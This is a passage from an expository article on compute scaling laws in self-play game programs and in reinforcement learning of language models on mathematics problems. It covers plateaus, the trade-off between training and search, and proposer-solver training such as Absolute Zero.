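Jones also tested whether results on small boards predict results on large ones, by fitting the curves to the smaller boards only and comparing the predictions with the frontiers on the rest. The error was small and shrank exponentially as the fit included more boards. Performance did not jump suddenly at any board size or level of compute. A developer could therefore have estimated the compute needed for perfect 9×9 play from experiments that used much less. However, even on the 9×9 board, the straight part of the frontier covers less than a factor of 10,000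 in compute, because it ends once play is perfect.

### Why single runs level off while the frontier keeps rising

Each training run uses a network of fixed size, while the frontier tracks the best result at each level of compute, whatever the network's size. A small network can play many games with little compute because it evaluates positions quickly, but it soon reaches the limit of its capacity. A large network improves more slowly per unit of compute but ends up stronger. Someone who trained only one small network would see a plateau and might conclude that self-play had stopped working, although a larger network would get past it.

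Neumann and Gros worked out how network size and compute are related, using Connect Four and Pentago. In Pentago, players try to line up five marbles and end each turn by rotating a quarter of the board. They have up to 288 possible moves per turn, compared with at most seven in Connect Four. The researchers trained networks of many sizes with 300 simulations per move, repeated each training run six times, and calculated Elo ratings for 1,326 Connect Four agents and 714 Pentago agents.

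When every network trained long enough for further training to matter little, playing strength $s$ grew as a power of the number of parameters $N$. Along the compute frontier, strength grew as a power of training compute:

$$s\propto N^{\alpha_N},\qquad s\propto C^{\alpha_C}.$$

| Exponent | Connect Four | Pentago |
|---|---|---|
| Network size, $\alpha_N$ | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Training compute, $\alpha_C$ | 0.55 | 0.55 |
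| Best network size for a given compute | 0.62 | 0.63 |

The last row follows from the other two. If the best network at every budget reaches the same fraction of its eventual strength, then $N^{\alpha_N}\propto C^{\alpha_C}$, and therefore

$$N_{\text{opt}}\propto C^{\,\alpha_C/\alpha_N}.$$

The network sizes on the frontier closely matched this prediction. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the network about 4.2 times as large and use the remaining factor of 2.4 for more training.

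Picking the best agent at each budget could make the frontier look better than a typical run. Neumann and Gros therefore averaged the ratings over the six repeats of each run, and the exponents barely changed.

Neumann and Gros also found that networks kept improving long after a larger network would have made better use of the compute. A developer who trains a network until it stops improving has therefore usually chosen one that is too small. They suspect that DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which both improved little over long stretches at the end of training. If the scaling law from Connect Four and Pentago applied to those programs, networks up to a hundred times larger would have made better use of the same compute. But Go and chess are much bigger games, and DeepMind used a different type of network, so this is only a reason to suspect that its networks were too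 small.

### Checking the plateau against perfect play

In Connect Four, the largest networks stopped gaining from extra parameters because they were already playing almost perfectly. Neumann and Gros tested them against a solver, a program that calculates perfect moves, and found that the agents at the plateau were within 10 Elo points of it.

No solver could play whole games of Pentago, so Neumann and Gros built a near-perfect opponent. They gave their best agent ten times as much search and, for the first 17 turns of each game (counting both players' turns), restricted it to moves that a four-terabyte database lists as optimal. The largest agents came close to this opponent. The evidence is somewhat weaker than for Connect Four, because the opponent's later moves came from the same training method as the agents themselves.

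In both games, then, the only limit on the frontier was perfect play. In games this small, developers with faster-growing compute would not keep the lead that Fogelson and colleagues expect to last, because everyone eventually plays perfectly.

The networks' accuracy would have been a misleading measure of this progress. Neumann and Gros used a solver to label positions from random Connect Four games, then measured how well the fully trained networks predicted the results. As the networks grew, the error fell and then rose, even though the larger networks won more games. Positions from random games may be a poor test for strong players. When Neumann and Gros later used positions from the agents' own games, larger networks matched the solver more closely.

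### Why Hex has a steeper slope

Hex has a compute exponent of about 1.3, more than twice the 0.55 of Connect Four and Pentago. Gaining 400 Elo points therefore takes about 6 times as much compute in Hex and 66 times as much in the other two games. Two developers could both see a steady scaling law but need very different amounts of compute for the same improvement.

Nobody has explained this difference. Neumann and Gros suggest it may come from the games or from the networks, since Jones varied both the number of layers and their width, while they varied only the width. They also deliberately left most training settings at their defaults, and tuning them could change the exponents. The near-identical results for Connect Four and Pentago may mean whole classes of games share an exponent, but two games are too few to tell. The lower exponent is evidence against the random-number contest as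 a general explanation, because twice the compute wins only 59% of the points in Connect Four.

### The exchange rate between training and search

A program's strength depends on both its training and how much it searches during a game. To see how one can replace the other, Jones took models trained on the 9×9 board and varied their searches from 1 to 512 nodes.

Each model's rating followed an S-curve as the search grew, so extra search eventually brought little improvement. Gwern's argument about reasoning models starts from the same pattern. A tree search given unlimited time would solve Hex, so a plateau at a few hundred nodes shows only that further improvement takes much more search.

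Jones then compared all the combinations of training and search that reached the same rating. Ten times as much training compute replaced about 15 times as much search compute. If $T$ is the compute spent during play, a fixed rating therefore requires

$$T\propto C^{-\log_{10}15}\approx C^{-1.18}.$$

By this formula, cutting a 512-node search to a single node would take about 200 times as much training. With one node, the program plays its network's top move without searching, so further training can make it stronger but can't replace any more search.

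Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training, and in absolute terms it does. One network that reached perfect 9×9 play needs about 500,000 operations to evaluate a position, or 32 million for a 64-node search. Suppose a developer trains such a network with $10^{16}$ operations instead of $10^{15}$. The search can then shrink to about 4 nodes, which saves 30 million operations on each move. After about 300 million moves, the total savings equal the extra $9\times10^{15}$ operations of training. Jones's explanation is that search needs less compute because it only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to improve play across all positions.

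The steady exchange rate is good news for the search-and-distil loop. Over the whole range Jones tested, networks in Hex could absorb the benefit of deeper searches without needing a larger multiple of training compute to match each doubling of search. However, the rate comes from one small game, and the chess networks described in the previous section remained hundreds of points short of their searches.

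Network size complicates the trade-off when time per move is short. Neumann and Gros gave fully trained Connect Four agents equal compute per move, so agents with larger networks ran fewer simulations. Strength rose with network size, but the largest networks fell short of the trend. With more compute per move, the trend continued to larger networks.

### Learning common positions first

The scaling laws may come partly from how often different positions occur. In a simplified game with $m$ possible moves on every turn, there are $m^d$ positions after $d$ turns, and each occurs in a fraction $1/m^d$ of randomly played games. If we rank all positions from most to least common, the position at rank $n$ therefore has a frequency of roughly $1/n$. Word frequencies follow the same pattern, which is known as Zipf's law.

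*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) found the same pattern in the training games of its Connect Four and Pentago agents. The frequency fell as $n^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between about 0.8 and 1.0. Random play under the real rules also produced a power law, so the pattern comes mainly from how the game branches and does not require any particular strategy.

An existing theory of language models uses Zipf's law to explain their scaling laws. It assumes that a network learns separate skills in order of how often the training data call for them, and that each skill takes up the same amount of the network's capacity. After learning the $n$ most common skills, the network still fails whenever it needs one of the others. Their total frequency is proportional to

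$$\sum_{k>n}k^{-\alpha}\approx\frac{n^{1-\alpha}}{\alpha-1}\qquad(\alpha>1).$$

A larger network has room for more skills, so error falls as a power law in network size. On this view, gains continue because there are always rarer skills left to learn, and each further improvement takes more resources because those skills come up less often.

Neumann and Gros tested the central assumption by comparing their Connect Four agents' evaluations with a solver's. Larger networks had lower errors, and the error rose steadily as positions became rarer. The increase is surprising because the common positions are harder to evaluate. They are mostly openings, with nearly the whole game still to come, and the solver needed far more time for them than for rare positions near the end.

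A second experiment changed the distribution of positions directly. AlphaZero programs have a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly they choose among good moves. Lowering it during test games made agents repeat the same lines of play, and the exponent for network size also changed. Neumann and Gros conclude that the new mix of positions caused the change, because the agents' chance of choosing an optimal move stayed constant over the temperature range used. At the lowest temperatures, though, a few popular games made up 75–90% of all positions, and it is hard to tell how much those games alone affected the result.

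The theory does not yet predict the exponents of game programs. Its formula requires $\alpha$ above 1, but $\alpha$ was mostly below 1 in the training games. Positions are also not separate skills, because learning one helps with many others. In addition, Elo depends on evaluation errors in a complicated way. Neumann and Gros acknowledge that a full theory is missing.

### When larger networks play worse

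In two other games, Oware and checkers, strength rose steadily with network size up to a point and then fell, a pattern researchers call inverse scaling. A large network can represent any strategy that a smaller one can, so the problem must lie in the training. Oware agents trained with different settings reached higher ratings, so reaching perfect play does not explain the drop.

Neumann and Gros trace the failure to the way these games end. Players of Oware and checkers capture pieces until few are left, so many different games finish in the same small set of positions. Two kings on a checkers board, for example, can be arranged in only 992 ways. Connect Four and Pentago boards fill up instead, and the number of possible endings is enormous.

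The most common positions in Oware are openings, but beyond about rank 164 by frequency, more than 80% are from late in the game. Small networks have little capacity left for these late positions after learning the openings. Larger networks learned the late positions much better but evaluated the openings worse than the small networks did. This is a bad tradeoff because search can handle an almost empty board even with little guidance, while a poor opening can decide the game.

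The largest network had learned the openings early in training and then partly forgotten them. Neumann and Gros suggest that the correct evaluation of an opening keeps changing as the players improve, while the value of a position with three seeds left barely depends on how well they play. Earlier research found that changing training targets can leave some of a network's neurons permanently inactive. This might make a large network lose its knowledge of openings but keep its knowledge of endings.

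This explanation is still a hypothesis. Removing the late positions from the training data did not solve the problem, and the evidence is less clear in checkers than in Oware. In their 2022 study, Neumann and Gros suspected a different cause, which was that the program encodes an Oware board as a list of numbers rather than a grid of yes-or-no entries. They had seen the same failure in a toy game with similar inputs, and fixed it there by restoring AlphaGo Zero's safeguard, which tests each new network against the current one.

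Whatever the cause, the limit came from the method, since the game still had room for better play, and enlarging the network would have made the results worse. Go and chess should be less vulnerable to the mechanism that Neumann and Gros propose, because Go games usually end with many stones on the board and checkmate can happen while most pieces remain.

### How far the small games can be trusted

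These experiments used small games with exact rules, and networks that are tiny by current standards. The network that reached perfect 9×9 Hex play had about 500,000 parameters, while large language models have many billions. In most other fields, developers also have no perfect player to show them the best possible performance.

Most of the ratings came from games among the agents themselves, which could distort the results. Elo represents strength as a single number, so it fails if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Agents trained in the same way may also share weaknesses that none of them can exploit.

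Both research teams checked whether weaknesses shared by the agents could explain the scaling laws. Jones rated every snapshot again by having it play one top-rated opponent. The frontier kept its shape, but the slope was 600 points per tenfold increase in compute instead of 510, and each extra row multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by almost 10 instead of 7. Neumann and Gros rated their Connect Four agents only against versions of the solver weakened to varying degrees, and got almost the same exponent for network size. Shared weaknesses therefore do not explain the laws, although the exact slopes depend on the opponents.

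### Long runs in Go and chess

Go and chess are tests of whether self-play keeps working when programs are still far from perfect play. The best public record comes from KataGo, an open-source Go program. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) describes a 19-day run that began self-play with a small network, trained the next larger network on the same games, and then switched self-play to the larger one.

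According to KataGo's project page, a later, longer run trained for 157 days between December 2019 and June 2020, on up to about 46 graphics processors. Better training methods helped it pass the earlier run's final strength within 12 to 14 days. The table compares two network sizes from this run, measured in blocks (groups of layers). The smaller network had stopped generating games by day 39 but continued to train on its successors' games.

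| Day of training | Elo, 20 blocks | Elo, 40 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| About 47 | 1,346 | 1,406 |
| 78 | 1,455 | 1,554 |
| 117 | 1,529 | 1,687 |
| About 145 | 1,539 | 1,690 |
| 157 | 1,645 | 1,919 |

As in Hex, the smaller network fell further behind as training went on. The strongest network's gains also slowed, from roughly 1,000 points per tenfold increase in total processor time between days 7.5 and 38.5 to about 680 between days 38.5 and 117, based on the reported number of processors. These figures favor the larger networks, because every network got the same number of simulations per move and each simulation takes longer on a larger network.

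Between days 117 and 145, the 40-block network gained only 3 rating points. The developers tried adding outside data during this period, with mixed results. They then cut the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the network, to a seventh of its previous value in two stages. The network gained 229 points in less than two weeks. A developer who stopped on day 145 could have mistaken the month of flat ratings for a ceiling. But developers can't keep lowering the learning rate, because at very low rates the network hardly changes. The jump is therefore weak evidence of how fast later gains would come.

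A public run, in which volunteers contribute computing power, continued from the 2020 networks and had surpassed them by 2024. The news page of KataGo's training site shows that the project was still adopting new networks in 2026. In March it released a strong network that a contributor had trained mostly on existing KataGo games with a new optimiser, the algorithm that updates the parameters. In April it began using a large network that the same contributor had helped to train for self-play. The project also planned to switch its self-play to transformers. Its history combines more rounds of the loop with repeated changes to the student, so it can't give a clean exponent for either.

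*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports a self-play run with vision transformers, a type of network designed for images. Larger networks reached higher ratings but soon levelled off. When the researchers trained the transformer on games from KataGo's self-play instead, it became stronger than it had by training on its own games. The network was evidently still able to improve, but its own games no longer provided what it needed to do so.

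In chess, a new network design made Leela Chess Zero much stronger. The project's *Transformer Progress* (2024) reports that, without search, its transformer was 270 Elo points stronger than its best older convolutional network, with fewer parameters and less computation. In the final of one computer championship, Leela had lost 19 pairs of games to Stockfish and won only 2. For the next two seasons, the project reports 9 pairs lost and 5 won. If an older Leela network had stopped improving, the cause would have been a limit of its design, since much stronger chess was still possible.

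Ratings against outside opponents help check such progress. An independent tester's page, *Lc0 or other GPU-Neural Nets versus Stockfish 15.1 testing*, rates Leela's networks from 1,000 games each against a fixed version of Stockfish. In March 2024, the newest snapshot of the transformer was rated above an intermediate one but below an earlier one. The margin of error is around 15 points, so a small reversal may be chance, but more training does not guarantee that each new network will be stronger.

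Human opponents provide a rougher check. 강's *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (2026) reported that the top-ranked Go professional, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one in July 2026. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin had a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points on the board. KataGo had 20 seconds per move, while Shin had five hours plus 30 seconds per move after that. The handicap shows how far ahead the program is in an even game, but three games cannot show whether it is still improving. Showing that would take matches on the same terms between human professionals and several generations of KataGo.

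## The whole loop in language models with a fixed set of problems

Unlike a program that learns through self-play, a language model that trains on a fixed set of mathematics problems can only write new solutions to the same problems. Its performance therefore plateaus more easily than in board games, and the plateau is harder to explain because there is no perfect solver to compare the model with.

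### The first loops

The 2022 method STaR was an early version of the loop. As Singh and colleagues describe it, the model wrote one solution to each problem, always choosing the most probable next token, and trained on the solutions that reached the correct answer. If its solution was wrong, the problem added no training data unless the model was given the answer first. A 2023 method, rejection sampling fine-tuning, randomly sampled many solutions per problem but ran only one round.

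Singh and colleagues combined random sampling with several rounds, which worked better than a single round, and larger models gained more than smaller ones. The gains shrank after a couple of rounds, and they suspected overfitting. The loop's two steps form an expectation–maximization algorithm, which guarantees that a lower bound on the log-probability of success never falls from one round to the next. This guarantee covers only the training problems, so overfitting is consistent with the theory.

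A fixed set also runs out of useful problems in a more mechanical way. GRPO compares each answer with the average of its group, so a problem teaches the model nothing when all the answers in the group are right or all are wrong. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ and writes 16 answers, the chance of a mixed group is

$$1-p^{16}-(1-p)^{16}.$$

This is almost 100% when $p$ is 50% and 81% when $p$ is 90%. It drops to 15% when $p$ is 99% or 1%, and to 1.6% when $p$ is 0.1%. As the model improves, it masters more of the problems while its success rate on the hardest stays near zero, so it learns less from each pass through the set.

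### Predicting a run of 100,000 GPU-hours

Reinforcement learning turns the separate rounds into a continuous process. In a study that appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to measure how far this can go.

Most of the experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters and 53,000 mathematics problems, of which the researchers set aside 1,000 for testing. In the standard setup, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 48 problems at every training step, and a program checked the final answers against the answer key. Every 100 steps, the researchers measured the average pass rate on the test problems. They fitted the saturating curve described earlier to these pass rates, leaving out roughly the first pass through the problems because scores rise unusually fast then.

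The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours, the same number DeepSeek used, on older chips, for the reinforcement learning of R1-Zero. They fitted the curve to the results between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours and used it to predict the rest. The predicted asymptote was 64.5%, and the measured pass rates followed the curve closely. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours gave 64.5% again, and fitting the whole run gave 65.5%. The power law that had wrongly predicted 100% was much less stable, and gave 74% when the fit started at 5,000 GPU-hours.

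The test was easier than it sounds, however. With the fitted values $B=1.70$ and $C_{\text{mid}}=10{,}909$ GPU-hours, the share of the possible gain that the run had already made when the prediction began was

$$\frac{1}{1+(10{,}909/50{,}000)^{1.70}}\approx 93\%.$$

By the end of the run, 98% of the total gain predicted by the formula had happened. Another 100,000 GPU-hours would add less than 2% of the total gain by the same formula, so the result is good evidence that this run had a ceiling. It is weaker evidence that a developer could foresee the ceiling from the early, steep part of a run. The study's shorter runs do not settle this either. Khatri and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 8,000 GPU-hours of those runs and predicted results up to 16,000, but with their standard settings about 90% of the gain had already happened by 8,000.

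### What moved the ceiling

To find out which choices matter, Khatri and colleagues started from a recipe similar to GRPO and changed one part at a time. One of the changes that raised the asymptote most was a fix for rounding errors. One program writes the answers while another updates the model, and small differences in their arithmetic give the same token slightly different probabilities. Training relies on the ratio

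$$\rho=\frac{p_{\text{train}}(\text{token})}{p_{\text{gen}}(\text{token})}$$

to correct for the fact that the answers came from a slightly older version of the model. Rounding errors distort this ratio. When the researchers computed the network's last layer with 32-bit numbers in both programs, the asymptote rose from 52% to 61%. A developer who had only used the lower precision could have mistaken 52% for the limit of reinforcement learning.

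The loss function also mattered. The baseline used a loss called DAPO, which limits how far a single update can move the model. A token in a correct answer stops contributing to the update once it has become more than about 26% more probable than when the model wrote it. An alternative called CISPO limits the token's weight but still includes it in the update. CISPO reached a much higher asymptote than DAPO, perhaps because some of the tokens that DAPO drops are the rare steps that made an answer correct. DAPO's asymptote also depended on the limit, rising as the researchers loosened it and then falling.

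Other choices mainly changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling. For example, letting the program that writes the answers keep running during each update, and switch to the new version of the model even in the middle of an answer, reduced idle time and made training much more efficient, but only slightly affected the ceiling. Different ways of averaging the loss or scaling the rewards also had little effect on the ceiling.

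The distinction between speed and ceiling became less clear when Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe they call ScaleRL. They undid one choice at a time, in runs that each used 16,000 GPU-hours. All the ceilings were within 2 percentage points, which is also the margin of error they estimated from three repeats of the same run. Even going back to the lower precision or the DAPO loss made little difference, apparently because other parts of the recipe also prevented the problems those two changes had fixed. The precision fix still helped when the researchers trained a larger model.

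Some of the weaker recipes broke down before reaching a plateau. Answers tend to grow longer during training, so the length limit cuts off more of them. Once 10–15% of answers were cut off, performance typically fell and did not recover without intervention. The baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and a recipe modelled on DeepSeek's after 6,000. Such a run may never reach the asymptote fitted to its curve.

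Larger changes to the setup moved the ceiling even with the improved recipe.

| Setup | Asymptote | GPU-hours to half of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, standard | 61.0% | 2,542 |
| 8 answers per problem instead of 16 | 58.5% | 2,542 |
| 32 answers per problem | 59.5% | 2,936 |
| Batch size 2,048 instead of 768 | 64.5% | 10,909 |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 64.5% | 11,272 |
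| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 71.0% | 4,242 |

Longer answers and larger batches both slowed early progress but raised the final level, so a short comparison would have favoured the worse setup. The larger model took longer than the standard setup to reach half of its gain, but it overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of that model's reinforcement learning compute. Its ceiling was about 71%, 10 percentage points higher, so errors in the answer key did not cause the 61% plateau.

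The number of answers per problem made little difference because the total number of answers per step stayed the same. Sampling more answers per problem makes each group more likely to be mixed, but fewer problems fit in a step. For problems that the model solves 1% of the time, 48 problems with 16 answers each give about 7.1 mixed groups per step, and 24 problems with 32 answers each give about 6.6.

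The formula that Khatri and colleagues fitted assumes a fixed model and fixed training data, so each asymptote belongs to a particular combination of model, data and recipe. In Hex, each network also levelled off, but the best result across networks kept rising. Tracing that best result for language models would require long runs at many model sizes, and this study has only two. Its curves also measure the pass rate on new problems from the same collection as the training problems. In runs with small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving early while that pass rate was still rising.

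### How the starting model shapes the gains

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, compared more model sizes in shorter runs. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems, sorted from easy to hard, and repeated every configuration three times. For the error rate $L$ on 500 held-out problems and the training compute $C$, they fitted

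$$\log L=-k\log C+E,$$

where $k$ and $E$ depend on the model. Ten times the compute then multiplies the error rate by $10^{-k}$. The table shows what their values of $k$ imply, both for base models, which have only learned to predict text, and for models that developers have also trained to follow instructions.

| Parameters | Errors removed by 10× compute, base model | Instruction-tuned model |
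|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| 1.5 billion | 7.5% | 1.4% |
| 3 billion | 3.8% | 3.5% |
| 14 billion | 14.5% | 9.9% |

Larger models generally gained more from the same increase in compute, with one exception among the base models. But even the 14-billion-parameter base model would need about 27,000 times the compute to halve its error rate, so a developer would soon run out of money.

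The power law also cannot hold indefinitely for any one model. When Tan and colleagues trained each model until it stopped improving, the larger models finished with fewer errors, so each size had its own plateau. Their law is compatible with the saturating curve if the law describes only training before the plateau.

Tan and colleagues found that the largest model did best at every level of compute they tested. In Hex, by contrast, small networks are the better choice when compute is limited. Tan and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text before reinforcement learning begins. A Hex network starts from nothing, while a large language model has already been trained with far more compute, which the comparison leaves out. They also expect the advantage of size to weaken eventually.

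Their experiments also measured how often a model can reuse the same problems, by drawing a fixed number of training examples from smaller and smaller sets of problems. Results for a model with 7 billion parameters stayed about the same until each problem appeared 25 times, and overfitting was clear at 100. Judging by the length of the first pass, the 16,000-hour runs by Khatri and colleagues went through their problems very roughly ten times, so repetition is unlikely to be the main reason those runs levelled off.

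*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* examined the role of pretraining directly, using chess as a small-scale substitute for mathematics. The researchers pretrained language models on move sequences from human games, then taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. They then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, rewarding the models only if every move was correct. They started this last step from different stages of pretraining, which let them separate the effects of pretraining and reinforcement learning.

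Models that had become better at predicting human games solved more puzzles after the same amount of reinforcement learning. The rank correlation was between 0.93 and 0.99, depending on the amount of compute. Models that had seen more games also improved faster. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute to use for reinforcement learning rose from 5% when total compute was small to 32% when it was large. A language model with 1 billion parameters showed the same pattern in mathematics when the researchers varied its pretraining from 10 to 200 billion tokens.

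Most of the chess runs were too short to reveal a ceiling. Only the runs with the 20-million-parameter model provided enough data to estimate one. In those runs, pretraining quality also predicted the ceiling. A developer whose reinforcement learning has levelled off may therefore get further by starting again from a better pretrained model, even when training on the same problems.

### How far ahead the curves can predict

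Cheng and colleagues tested whether fitted curves also predict results on benchmarks unlike the training problems. They trained one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems. They fitted saturating and log-linear curves to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, for a total of nearly twice the compute.

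On most mathematics benchmarks and on the average across benchmarks, the predictions remained reliable up to twice the compute, although the log-linear curve increasingly overestimated the second run as that run levelled off. On programming and planning tasks, the results were noisier and the predictions less accurate. For the game agents that Zheng and colleagues studied, Elo ratings followed a line fairly well much further, up to 100 times the fitted compute.

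The asymptotes were less reliable than the curves. The fitted asymptote for the second run's scores on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench was 48.5% when Cheng and colleagues measured compute in GPU-hours, but 38.0% when they counted training steps. The model had improved from 29.4% to 36.7%, which was 38% of its possible gain by the first estimate and 85% by the second. On the mathematics benchmark MATH500, the fitted asymptote for the first run was 100%, the highest value the fit allowed. Cheng and colleagues warn against reading such numbers as long-run ceilings.

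They also offer a theoretical reason why both curves fit short runs. They prove that, in a simplified model of learning, each curve approximates the true progress over a short range, with an error that shrinks as the square of the range.

Scores outside mathematics could also fall. Training on mathematics alone raised the model's score on a planning benchmark from 54.3% to 66.1%, but lowered its score on using software tools from 30.9% to 22.7%. In one case, the trained model made the correct request to a tool, then spoiled its answer by inventing the rest of the conversation. Tan and colleagues likewise found steady gains on new mathematics benchmarks, very small gains in programming and science, and a rising error rate on logic puzzles. A curve for mathematics alone can therefore misrepresent how the whole model is changing.

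### Whether training reaches new problems

A rising pass rate can mean that the model now solves problems it could never solve before, or that it solves the same problems more consistently. If training only improves consistency, a model that keeps training on the same problems will stop improving once it reliably solves every problem it could originally solve with enough attempts.

Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning mostly does the latter. As Cheng and colleagues recount, Yue's team found that trained models did better when given a few attempts per problem, but that the original models matched or overtook them when given many. The same year, however, the ProRL researchers reported that their trained model found solution strategies beyond those of the original. According to Khatri and colleagues, ProRL trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 2,000 steps,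 or 16,000 GPU-hours, on a mixture of reasoning tasks. To keep the long training stable, it used techniques such as a penalty for moving too far from a reference model and occasional resets.

Cheng and colleagues found both patterns in one model. They sampled 1,024 answers per problem from Qwen3-14B-Base before and after training on mathematics. In BoxNet, the last task in the table, the model must plan how to move boxes to target squares.

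| Benchmark | Solved in 1 attempt | Within 16 | Within 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0% → 87.1% | 91.4% → 93.4% | 97.8% → 96.6% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 15.7% → 33.5% | 51.4% → 67.2% | 90.0% → 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 12.0% → 24.0% | 33.2% → 51.2% | 76.7% → 83.3% |
| CodeContests (programming) | 19.7% → 25.8% | 42.7% → 46.3% | 63.1% → 63.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 36.7% → 46.0% | 91.1% → 84.5% | 100% → 97.5% |
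| BoxNet (planning) | 3.8% → 9.9% | 17.9% → 28.7% | 34.0% → 51.0% |

With 1,024 attempts, coverage fell on three benchmarks and rose on three. The decline on GPQA-Diamond means little, because its questions are multiple choice and a model that guesses at random will eventually get every one right. Lucky guesses can also inflate the original model's coverage on other benchmarks. Cheng and colleagues cite work showing that comparisons can change when researchers check the reasoning as well as the final answer.

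The column for 16 attempts may matter most for the search-and-distil loop, because these training runs sampled 16 answers per problem. In that column, the trained model was ahead on everything except the multiple-choice test. On MATH500, the original model overtook it only somewhere between 64 and 256 attempts. A loss that appears only with that many attempts would not immediately weaken the next round of training, but it could matter later, when the remaining problems are ones the model rarely solves.

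Some of the shifts at 1,024 attempts are too small to interpret. Each AIME set has 30 problems, and the decline on AIME 2024 comes from two of them. In 1,024 attempts, the original model had solved one three times and the other once. The rise on AIME 2025 also comes from two problems, one of which the trained model solved only once. Another sample could easily have reversed some of these changes, and a statistical test on either set gives $p=0.5$.

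Other changes are too large to be chance. One programming problem asks for the sum of the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The original model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, using sorting to avoid comparing every pair. After training on mathematics and programming, all 1,024 of its programs were too slow. By contrast, Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT solved one BoxNet puzzle in none of 1,024 attempts before training on mathematics and in 749 afterwards. The initial result is compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.29%, so training must have increased the rate at least about 250-fold.

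### Training as a change of strategy

To explain why coverage can move in either direction, Cheng and colleagues divide each solution into a strategy $z$, such as sorting the numbers first, and its execution $y$. The probability of a solution to problem $x$ is then

$$\pi(z,y\mid x)=\pi(z\mid x)\,\pi(y\mid x,z).$$

Training raises the probability of strategies that work on the training problems, and this preference carries over to new problems that the model represents in a similar way. Let $S$ be the set of strategies that training favours on a new problem, $M$ the set that would actually solve it, and $\pi_0$ the original model's probabilities. Under simplifying assumptions, after long training with a very weak penalty for change, the chance of picking a strategy that works is

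$$\frac{\pi_0(S\cap M)}{\pi_0(S)}.$$

The model drops every strategy outside $S$ and uses the rest in their original proportions. Suppose that before training it tries direct calculation 90% of the time, listing all the cases 9.9% of the time, and working backwards from the goal 0.1% of the time, and that only working backwards solves the new problem. If it carries out each strategy perfectly, the original model has a 64% chance of solving the problem within 1,024 attempts. If training keeps only listing cases and working backwards, the chance per attempt rises tenfold to 1%, and 1,024 attempts almost always succeed. If training keeps only direct calculation and listing cases, the chance falls to zero. The average pass rate may rise either way, because most problems need one of the common strategies.

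This helps reconcile Yue and colleagues' results with ProRL's. When the original model can solve nearly every problem given enough attempts, as on MATH500, training can add few problems and may lose some that the model solved only rarely. When the original model seldom succeeds, as on BoxNet, training can add many more. Cheng and colleagues note that ProRL also found its largest gains where the starting coverage was low. Coverage also depends on the training data. Adding programming problems raised Qwen's BoxNet coverage further, to 67%, but lowered its CodeContests coverage to 60.5%, even though its single-attempt success rate on CodeContests rose to 31.6%.

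The theory assumes a fixed list of strategies, so it cannot show whether training ever creates a new one. It does prove that coverage can widen without new strategies. In practice, the difference between a new strategy and a very rare one is a matter of degree, because a strategy that would appear once in a billion attempts is effectively new to a developer who can run only a thousand.

Cheng and colleagues also checked whether training on mathematics changed the methods the model used. They took 16 answers to each of 240 questions before and after training, and had another language model group them by method. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, which fits the idea that training concentrates on fewer strategies. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that did not appear among the original model's 16 answers to the same question. Many of these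 methods were probably not new, because a method that the original model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

The effects of reinforcement learning are easier to examine in chess, because researchers can measure the probability a model gives each legal move. In the chess experiments described above, training on easy puzzles mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three. But it also strengthened wrong moves the model already preferred, and did so more often as the puzzles became harder. These effects partly cancelled out. The share of puzzles solved in one attempt kept rising, but for the larger models the share solved within 16 attempts stayed nearly flat. Additional pretraining often raised the 16-attempt share more than using the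 same compute for reinforcement learning.

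## Where new problems come from when the old ones are used up

A program that learns Go through self-play always has suitable practice because its opponent improves along with it. Two copies of the same network are equally strong, so each has an expected score of 50%, whether they are beginners or stronger than any human. A problem on a fixed list stays equally hard, so as the model's strength grows from a hundredth of the problem's difficulty to a hundred times that difficulty, its success rate rises from about 1% to about 99%.

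A problem that is much too easy or much too hard rarely teaches the model anything, because its attempts usually all succeed or all fail. On a hard problem with a success rate of one in 100,000, a model that makes eight attempts per round needs about 12,500 rounds on average to get its first success.

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) doubt that people can keep writing enough new problems. Good problems take expert effort, and a model that surpasses humans may have little to learn from the ones humans write. They instead use one model, the proposer, to write new problems for the model being trained, the solver. They trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in the early 2000s, in which one agent invented questions for another to answer. A proposer has to provide practice at the right level and a reliable way to judge the result, both of which are built into a board game.

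### Absolute Zero and R-Zero

In Absolute Zero, one language model plays both roles, and all its problems are about short Python programs. Each problem has a program, an input and an output, with one of the three hidden. Training repeats these steps:

1. As proposer, the model looks at a few of its earlier problems and writes a program and an input that differ from them.
2. Python runs the program twice. It rejects programs that crash, use forbidden packages or give two different outputs, and otherwise records the output.
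3. As solver, the model tries several times to supply the missing part, and Python checks each attempt.
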